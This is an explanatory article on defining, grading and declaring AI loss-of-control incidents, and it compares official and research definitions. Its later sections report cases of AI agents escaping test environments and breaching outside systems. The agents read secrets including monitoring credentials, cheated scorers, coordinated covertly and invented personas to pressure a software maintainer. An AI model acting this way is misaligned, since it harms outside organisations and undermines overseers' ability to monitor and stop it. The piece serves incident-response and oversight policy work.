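# How an AI loss of control is defined, graded and declared

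## What it means to declare a loss of control

A loss of control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Sources differ on how severe or lasting the situation must be to count. Laws, company safety policies and government guidance now refer to loss of control, or to lesser events that point towards it, and attach duties such as investigating, shutting the system down or notifying an authority. In practice, none of these duties begins until somebody decides that the event has happened. Declaring a loss of control means deciding that one has happened and telling others.

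The question became practical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reviewed the state laws on reporting such incidents and could not determine whether any required OpenAI to report this one.

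Specialists already knew about the gap. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), had found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

### Models, agents and control

The systems at issue are general-purpose models, trained on very large amounts of data, that can each write text, program a computer and interpret images. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Because a model learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, its developers cannot tell what it will do by reading its code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, says that the inner workings of models are still poorly understood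 and that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be.

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act over many steps towards a goal. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary US guidance on incidents with agents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. (Since that autumn US agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, where other sources write "AI".) According to the guidance, an agent typically consists of at least one model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. Larger set-ups contain many agents and further software that shares out the work among them.

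Suppose a company wants an agent to look for security holes in a practice copy of its payroll system. The engineers first tell the agent what to test and what to leave alone. They give it access only to the practice copy and route its network traffic through a gateway that allows only a short list of addresses. They monitor what it does, usually with the help of other software. If the agent strays, they correct or block it, and if that fails, they end the run. Before restarting it, they check that the barriers hold. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend all of these measures, and they also advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Telling the agent to stay inside the practice copy sets a limit, but the company has control only if it can notice a breach and respond to it.

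Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even those who write at length on the subject rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that is powerful and fast enough to cope with obstacles. In the payroll case, the logs do the sensing, the engineers decide, and the block or the shutdown is the intervention, so logs that arrive a day late are a failure of control even if the off switch works.

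Control also comes in degrees and at different levels. Engineers may lose control of one agent while keeping full control of the machines it runs on, and their company may lose control of both without people elsewhere in the country noticing. Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Anyone who declares a loss of control therefore has to specify who lost it and what they lost control of.

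### What a declaration does

An office worker who smells smoke can set off the fire alarm without knowing what is burning. The alarm empties the building, brings the fire brigade and warns people next door to look to their own safety. Similarly, health authorities often declare an outbreak before any laboratory has traced the source, and the declaration prompts hospitals to set aside beds, doctors to start reporting new cases and travellers to change their plans.

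Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the handling of an AI loss of control into detection, verification, response and recovery. A declaration comes after verification and starts the response. It gives engineers who had been investigating, for example, odd log entries grounds to stop every related run, revoke passwords, preserve the evidence and alert their superiors.

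Declaring a loss of control may also start a legal reporting deadline. California law gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). With deadlines that short, it matters a good deal when a company recognises that an event is reportable.

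And it lets other people protect themselves. A firm whose passwords an agent has stolen can change them, but only once it knows.

AI has no standard alarm of this kind yet. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, before there was a process for doing so. Within days the task force had put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

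### Four questions

Anyone who declares a loss of control has to determine whether the event counts as one, what caused it, how severe it is, and who must be told and by when.

Whether an event counts as a loss of control depends on the definition used. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and so breaches explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. Two careful engineers could disagree about whether reading one forbidden file is "significant".

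The cause matters because similar damage can call for different remedies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text that an agent mistakes for an order. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so they would not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident, though the event may still be a serious security breach. Gruetzemacher also draws a practical distinction between a system that works against the people trying to contain it and a runaway interaction among several systems. Cutting the connection stops the runaway interaction, but a system that resists containment may have prepared for that.

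The agencies suggest judging severity by what the agent did and how far it affected systems inside or outside the company, but they do not provide a scale. They ask each organisation to set up its own severity scoring and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, companies can give similar incidents very different ratings.

Several audiences must hear of a loss of control, and each needs different things at different speeds. The guidance has separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, also distinguishes reporting from information sharing. Sharing is the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.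 A report is a formal notification to a designated authority, so it requires a qualifying event.

The answers don't arrive in this order, each complete before the next. Working out whether an agent deceived anyone, or whether the event points to a larger danger, can take weeks and may need outside investigators. Arnold and Llerena object to laws that make reporting depend on such findings, because the purpose of a report is to produce that information. Where fast reporting would interfere with repairs, they would accept a bare notice first and the details later. Declarations generally seem to need the same approach, with provisional early answers and someone free to revise them.

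### Hazards, near-misses and incidents

In the payroll test, a wrongly configured gateway that would let the agent reach the live system is a hazard, even if nothing has happened yet. If the agent then drafts a plan to use the opening, and an engineer stops the run before it acts, the company has had a near-miss, which is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If the agent goes through the gateway and logs in to the live system, that is a control incident.

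Definitions of an incident differ. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many regulators consult, reserves "incident" for actual harm. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls a potential danger a "hazard". The definition of a serious hazard, as reproduced by the trade association techUK, covers any event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster. So an agent that logs in to the live payroll and changes nothing has caused a control incident for the US agencies but, arguably, only a hazard for the OECD.

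Real cases fall into this gap. Hoefer describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models was meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, though nobody had told it to file any, and it is hard to identify any harm that resulted. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

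Other dangerous industries collect near-misses along with accidents. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, finds that reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation and the riskier life sciences define incidents by clear criteria that include near-misses or early signs of harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats near-miss reporting as one of the choices that designers of a US system for AI have to make. Near-misses are useful because they expose the same weak barriers as accidents, with much less harm.

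Severity is separate from likelihood. Ortega cites a 1975 US study that estimated the worst reactor accident would cause 3,000 deaths within a short time. That number measures severity, and it would be the same whether such an accident happened once a century or once in a million years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reserves "loss of control" for a very severe outcome in which systems are outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The July break-in, by contrast, had limited severity but had actually occurred. It was still uncertain how likely the break-in made a worse event.

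People also confuse capability thresholds with reporting triggers. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that, once reached, obliges the developer to add safeguards. A reporting trigger is an event that obliges or asks the developer to notify an authority. A model can cross a threshold in a laboratory without any incident, and a fairly weak model can cause an incident if it has too much access.

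Ortega proposes that before releasing a frontier system, a developer write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. One claim in it might be that the system cannot help a technically skilled user without security expertise to discover and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident. If users show that the system does give such help, the developer would have an incident to report even if no attack had taken place. This definition depends heavily on how well the developer writes the case, because a vague claim is hard to weaken.

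### Declaring too late and declaring too often

Missing a real loss of control and declaring a false one are both harmful, and a rule that reduces one error tends to increase the other. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published Ortega's proposal, compares this to a company's cybersecurity team defining an incident. If the definition is too narrow, the team misses attacks, and if it is too wide, the team is overwhelmed with unnecessary work. If it is too complicated, the attackers carry on while the team debates whether the event qualifies.

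OpenAI's experience shows the harm that delay can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not grasp the significance of this. They opened only a security incident, and the tests resumed after repairs. Within a week, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that before the incident ended, the agents had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The delay had therefore put at risk part of OpenAI's ability to monitor the agents. Somani and colleagues warn of a more extreme case, in which a system gains so much control over resources before anyone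 detects the danger that it can no longer be contained.

A company can also recognise an event promptly but report it late. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to inform the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

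Declaring a loss of control too often wastes staff time, and repeated false alarms lead people to ignore later ones. The response can also do damage. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that cannot see how far an incident reaches may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Gruetzemacher's most extreme measures are shutdowns of networks and power supplies, which could break supply chains and cut off life-support equipment. Officials who know this will hesitate to order a shutdown, so Gruetzemacher wants societies to prepare for the side effects, which would reduce the harm and make officials willing to act sooner.

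Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. They add that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, companies have a reason to assess less.

In elementary decision theory, declaring is the better choice once the probability that the event is real exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed event. If a miss would be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. Nobody can estimate M reliably for a loss of control, and in practice it grows with every hour of delay. F varies enormously with what the declaration triggers. An unnecessary phone call to a regulator does almost no harm, while an unnecessary national power cut does a great deal, so it would be odd to require the same evidence for both.

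Several of the proposals are ways of making F small. For accidental losses of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, modelled on trading halts on stock exchanges and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. Arnold and Llerena propose that a wide range of events trigger a light report, and that the narrow definitions apply only to more burdensome disclosures.

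Arnold and Llerena disagree with Ortega about how quickly incidents should be reported. Ortega wants notice within 24 hours of discovery for every incident in which a publicly released system threatens national security. Arnold and Llerena think many events, including the Hugging Face breach, could be reported later so that the company can deal with the problem first. They differ largely because they expect the recipient to do different things with the report. The agency in Ortega's proposal may have to coordinate an emergency containment, and a day is already a long time to wait for that. Arnold and Llerena mainly want governments to learn from what happened, so a fuller account a few weeks later may be more useful.

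## How official bodies and researchers define loss of control

People need to agree on what counts as a loss of control before they can weigh false alarms against missed events, and so far there is little agreement. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions from laws, policy papers and research, and found none that officials could share and act on. Some definitions apply only to machines more intelligent than people, while others apply to any sufficiently capable machine. Some concern control and others concern oversight, which differ because a person can watch a system without being able to stop it. The definitions also differ on whether people can ever regain control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) quotes a policy specialist who said the term covers a "very wide spectrum".

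Stix and colleagues also checked whether older industries had a definition they could use. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In the nuclear sector it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or the loss of licensed radioactive material. In defence documents it can mean an enemy taking over a weapon, stolen information, mishaps in air combat or interference with command systems. Stix and colleagues concluded that these meanings varied too much to help, and added that other industries have not had to deal with a system that may itself drive the loss of control.

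Under the flight-path test, an aircraft is out of control as soon as it leaves its intended path, even if the pilot recovers it ten seconds later. The test may deserve more credit than it gets, because it makes clear who should be in control, what they should be controlling and what standard they are failing to meet. Most definitions of loss of control for AI leave at least one of these open.

### Definitions by outcome

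The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as hypothetical future scenarios in which nobody any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and there is "no clear path to regaining control". The definition does not specify a cause. Somebody may have designed the system to undermine control, or a technical problem may have led to behaviour that nobody wanted.

It also leaves open how much harm follows. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), states that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". One can imagine a program that copies itself between servers faster than anyone can delete it but does little harm.

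The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ends its definition differently: nobody controls the systems any longer, and getting them back under control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This changes whether some cases count as loss of control, because the test is now what recovery would take, while "no clear path" depended on what people know.

Suppose a government could certainly stop a rogue system, but only by cutting off a whole region's electricity for a month. Read literally, the 2025 wording excludes this case because there is a clear path to regaining control, though Stix and colleagues had thought the wording left it unsettled. The 2026 wording plainly includes it. Now suppose engineers have no idea on Monday how to stop a system, then find a cheap fix on Tuesday. The situation on Monday arguably met the 2025 definition, but it never met the 2026 one because regaining control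 turned out to be cheap.

The new wording is also incomplete, because it gives no figure for "extremely costly" and doesn't specify who bears the cost. A clean-up that bankrupts a start-up might be a minor expense for a national government.

Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 definition because it restricts the term to catastrophic cases, which need a different kind of response from ordinary failures. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes the definition's two cases by the planning each requires. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need plans for containing the system. If it would be impossible, no response plan can help, and only measures taken beforehand are useful, such as fitting power stations with physical shut-offs that only people can operate. Such measures could make regaining control costly rather than impossible. So whether an event counts as impossible to recover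 from depends on how well society has prepared as well as on what the AI can do.

Other outcome definitions include harm. Experts who met in Shanghai in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety described systems outside anyone's control that pose "catastrophic and existential risks". The definition in the RAND study by Somani and colleagues requires consequences that are unintended and "potentially catastrophic". The word "potentially" lets officials act on a forecast instead of waiting for the damage.

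### Definitions by ability

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists four risks that signatories must always assess, including loss of control. The code defines loss of control as the risks that arise when humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

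The code then lists where such risks may come from. A model's aims may not match human intentions or values. It may deceive people, seek power, resist changes to its goals or reason about itself. It may also copy or improve itself, or build other AI systems on its own. These are only possible sources, so a loss of control with another cause would still count. The loss also does not have to be permanent. Elsewhere, the code treats difficulty of reversal as a feature that contributes to a systemic risk but is not essential to it.

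The EU's definition refers to losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which could mean losing all three abilities or any one of them. Stix and colleagues take the second view and conclude that loss of control under this definition is arguably happening already. Their example is a coding agent that its user could not reliably direct, since it wiped a company's entire production database after receiving explicit instructions to change nothing. Under the international report's definition, the same event is far from a loss of control, because regaining control was simple.

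Their reading fits the sentence but perhaps not the code as a whole. Where the list of risks is unclear, signatories are supposed to interpret it in light of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A single wiped database would hardly meet that definition. The code also uses "loss of control" to tell developers what to assess in advance, so nobody has to decide under this definition whether one has occurred. The code has a separate term for events, "serious incident".

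An ability definition is attractive because people can test it before anything goes wrong, for example by ordering a shutdown and seeing whether the agent stops. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, which Bollinger and colleagues also quote, adds a test of whether the operator can still "revert the system to a previous safe state".

Such tests have limits, and "reliably" has no numerical threshold. If a company orders 300 shutdowns and all of them work, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. For a large developer running many agents, a rate just under 1% could still mean many failures. The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real shutdowns, which is doubtful because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognise that they are in a test. A model could in principle stop on command in every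 drill and still resist a real shutdown order.

### Definitions by event

NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" without using the phrase "loss of control". In such an incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight.

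"Significant" is the only part of the definition that concerns size, and the agencies do not define it.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection or by a backdoor, a hidden trigger deliberately built into a model. These exclusions make the definition harder to apply. Engineers may see in the logs within minutes that an agent sent files to a stranger, but they still have to find out whether it was following an instruction hidden on a web page.

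The limits can be explicit or implicit. If only explicit limits counted, a company could reduce its number of incidents by writing fewer rules. Nobody had explicitly told Anthropic's model not to file real visa applications, yet any reasonable person would have understood that a test with a practice form excluded it. Reviewers may still disagree about what an operator implied. Because the operator sets the limits, an agent can do harm without any control incident. For example, if a careless operator tells an agent to download everything on a small charity's website as fast as it can, the agent stays within its limits even if the website collapses.

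Under the US agencies' definition, an event can be a control incident even if it affects no one outside the company. It may happen while the company is developing, evaluating or using the agent, and it may stay entirely on the company's own machines. The agencies' near-miss category is broader still. The EU code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The EU threshold is higher, so an event that is a full control incident in the United States may be only a near miss in the EU.

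A footnote in the guidance compares control incidents with cybersecurity incidents. US law defines a cybersecurity incident as one that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security policies or the law. The agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a system or information.

An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as when an agent breaks into another firm's server without instructions. If a criminal breaks into the same server by hand, there is only a cybersecurity incident. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment, moves a robot arm when it should not or writes to strangers, there may be a control incident but no cybersecurity incident. A company that relies on its existing security team could easily miss these events, because the team is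 looking for damaged targets. The source also matters for the repair. Fixing the server removes one vulnerability, but the agent, and any other agent that runs on the same model, may find another.

### Whether the AI must be misaligned

None of these official definitions requires misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats misalignment as making loss of control more likely, and the EU code lists it as one possible source. NIST, NSA and CISA include cases in which an agent exploits a weakness that human error introduced.

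In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain why misalignment is different from loss of control. A system is aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues argue that an aligned system will remain controllable, but that developers may also be able to control a misaligned one with enough safety measures. Finding misalignment therefore does not show that anyone has lost control. Stix and colleagues disagree that an aligned system will remain controllable, because they think even a perfectly aligned one might occasionally malfunction badly enough for people to lose control of it.

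Uuk and colleagues take their own definition from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes four types of control. A system under explicit control follows orders literally, which fails with an order such as "disobey me". A system under implicit control interprets orders with common sense. A system under what Uuk and colleagues call intention-based control works out what people probably want. A system under delegated control does what it predicts people would approve of, without waiting for orders. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, so that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

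The requirement to predict is very demanding. No developer can reliably predict what a frontier model will do, so on a strict reading developers have never had this kind of control. Chin and colleagues mention an author who argues this and adds that people therefore cannot lose it. The requirement to steer is the more useful part of the definition.

In practice, Uuk and colleagues use the term very narrowly. Their review of 19 studies covers only systems that seek power, because recovery is harder when a system resists correction than when it is merely unpredictable. They judge loss of control in this sense "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence on systems released up to mid-2025 rather than a probability. The result has little bearing on agents that delete databases through carelessness.

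The UK's AI Security Institute uses the term more loosely. Its research agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, includes misuse that escalates out of control among the risks from autonomous systems, so a person may start the trouble. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, also from the institute, lists misuse by adversaries as one risk and developers losing control of highly intelligent systems as another.

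The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 tracks abilities that might help a system evade control. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though it saw no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Such results belong with capability thresholds, because they show what a model could do if it tried and cannot show that anybody has lost control.

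### Gradual loss

All the definitions so far best describe a system that does something it should not. People may also hand over control gradually, relying on AI for decisions and other important functions until they can no longer exercise control themselves, even though every system does what it was built to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control. Its discussion of loss of control focuses instead on active cases, in which systems undermine oversight.

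Gruetzemacher borrows the report's definition but not this restriction. Gruetzemacher's "accidental" loss of control includes cases where a society has depended on AI for so long that it has lost the skills to manage without it or cannot agree to switch it off. The definition's wording allows this, because regaining control would be extremely costly if switching the systems off caused a famine, whether or not any of them had ever resisted.

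Chin and colleagues go furthest in this direction. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably attain them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, the ordering systems of several supermarket chains might react to one another so badly that food stops reaching the shops. Every chain could switch off its own system, and no system would have exceeded its instructions, but the public would have lost control of its food supply. Chin and colleagues conclude that losses of control in their sense have long existed and need nothing close to superintelligence. Their definition captures what people care about, but it is too broad for an engineer to use in deciding when to raise an alarm.

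Speed is another difficulty. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reviews literature in which loss of control may be instantaneous or take years. A gradual loss has no obvious day on which to declare it. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain.

Researchers can still measure gradual loss of control, at least on a small scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Some researchers propose "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. A hospital could decide in advance how large a decline it would accept and treat a larger one as a warning, but nobody knows how to set such a limit for a whole society.

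### What each definition can be used for

The table compares the main definitions.

| Definition | Who loses control | Over what | How lasting | Harm required | Misalignment or intent required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Everyone | General-purpose AI systems | No clear way back | None stated | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone | General-purpose AI systems | Recovery extremely costly or impossible | None beyond the cost of recovery | No, though misalignment makes it likelier |
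| Somani and colleagues | Human overseers | An autonomous, general-purpose AI | Not stated | Potentially catastrophic consequences | No, but the consequences are unintended |
| European Commission | "Humans", not further specified | A model | May be temporary | None in the wording, but the risk must be systemic | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | The operator | An agent's actions | May be momentary | None | No, but nobody may have instructed the action |
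| Uuk and colleagues | Developers | An AI system's behaviour | Not stated | None stated | No, but their review covers only power-seeking systems |
| Chin and colleagues | Any person or group | Their own goals | Any length | Failure to set or attain goals | No |

The first column affects which cases a definition covers. If thieves steal a model and run it themselves, its developer has lost control, but the model is not outside anyone's control, so the international reports' definitions do not apply. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it can no longer shut down every copy, though each user can still switch off their own. It is unclear whether "humans" have lost the ability to shut down that model.

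The definitions differ even more in how soon they can be applied. Suppose an agent copies itself at 2 a.m. to a cloud provider that its operator does not use. By 3 a.m., an engineer has read the logs, found no sign of an outside attacker and can provisionally call it a control incident. At 4 a.m. the team orders a shutdown, but one copy keeps running, so the operator has lost the ability to shut it down, at least for the moment. A week later the cloud provider closes the account and the copy is gone. The event never met the 2026 report's definition, but nobody could have been sure of that until then.

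An outcome definition is therefore a poor basis for raising an alarm. People mostly learn whether control can be regained by trying to regain it, and by the time they are certain it can't be, a declaration can do little beyond warning others. Gruetzemacher suggests that in many cases catastrophic events may be much easier to detect and verify than smaller ones, which is probably true of their effects. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a system would need, among other things, the ability to evade oversight to cause such an event, and a system with that ability may be hard to notice while it is still easy to stop.

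The best defence of outcome definitions is that they were written for planning, not as alarms. The international reports help governments judge which risks deserve preparation, and a narrow term is useful for that purpose. If officials use the same words for a deleted database and for the end of human control over the future, the public may stop taking the words seriously. Stix and colleagues share this worry and respond by dividing loss of control into three degrees. A narrow definition can also set the threshold for extreme measures. Before a government cuts off a region's power, it should have good reason to believe that the alternative is an extremely costly or permanent loss of control. However, the government would have to act on a forecast, and the definition does not specify how confident the government should be.

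Event definitions have the opposite weakness, because they can capture too many minor events. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, and in one of every thousand an agent does something small that nobody asked for, such as tidying a file outside its folder. That makes 100 candidates a day, which stay out of the incident log only if reviewers decide they aren't "significant". Reviewers who interpret the word broadly will bury the serious cases among minor ones, while those who interpret it strictly will in effect be judging severity without a scale.

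The agencies can reply that a low threshold does little harm when crossing it has few consequences. Their guidance is voluntary, and they say that some of its practices may apply only to more severe incidents. They also avoid false alarms about loss of control by calling these events control incidents. Engineers can usually tell from the logs what an agent did and which limit it crossed, without first determining whether the model was misaligned or what it was trying to achieve. An event definition is therefore the most practical basis for opening an investigation, provided that someone then grades the result.

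A definition based on whether people can stop an AI is most useful for deciding whether to escalate. A failed shutdown is unambiguous and can be observed early. It is also a better guide to danger than the size of the first breach, because an operator who can stop an agent can usually limit what happens next. The weakness of this definition is that operators find out that a shutdown no longer works only if they try one.

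## Telling loss of control from malfunction, misuse and error

Suppose an agent in the payroll test copies 4,000 salary records to an outside server overnight. The engineers can see the transfer but not the reason for it. A bug may have sent a routine backup to the wrong address. An engineer may have given the agent too much access and a carelessly worded task. An outsider may have hidden an instruction in a file that the agent read. Or the agent may have had enough information to tell that the records were off limits and copied them anyway, because they helped it finish its task.

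Engineers need to find out whether an incident was a malfunction, misuse, an error or a loss of control, because the repairs differ. They can patch a bug or withdraw a password in minutes. If an outsider was involved, they have to look for other planted instructions and warn other companies. If the agent overstepped its limits, every agent running on the same model might do so too, and closing one gap leaves the others open. OpenAI learned this after the outage of early July 2026. According to its technical report, the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet a day later.

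The causes also overlap. People's mistakes often create the openings that agents use, so an engineer who finds a wrongly set switch has not yet ruled out the other causes.

### The known cases

The case closest to an ordinary malfunction is one that Stix and colleagues used as an example, in which a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a production database in 2025. The damage was real, but the agent did it to the system it was already working on.

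The break-in at Hugging Face went much further. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards its released models carry. Agents left the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

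OpenAI had further warnings after the one in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The outage followed on 4 July. Another alert on 19 July finally led to a full investigation. The next day, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI connected them with a break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

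OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes the models' actions as misaligned. It identifies four patterns behind them: the agents cheated to raise their scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at the company. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

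The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact the report, although the investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They could not question the main model involved. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances.

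Anthropic's four intrusions also happened in hacking exercises, all built by the same outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The table combines Anthropic's account with details from TechSpot.

| Model | What it did | How it treated evidence that its targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one security firm's leaked credentials to enter a live database | Mostly called the internet a simulation and carried on |
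| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into a company's application | Decided that it was in a copy of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |
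| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 old transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light only in August. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

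In July, Anthropic called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as quoted by Forkast. The harness is the software around the test. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now calls the behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and pursued a narrow task recklessly. Anthropic also stresses that each model worked alone, stuck to its exercise and never tried to conceal what it had done.

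The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, except that it had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, an alert came on the morning of 28 July, and AISI ended every run within an hour. AISI calls the behaviour "unsanctioned" and points out that no agent escaped from anything. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior", presumably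 after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

Other developers have had such cases. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google disclosed this to the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. CNN reported a further case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal is another.

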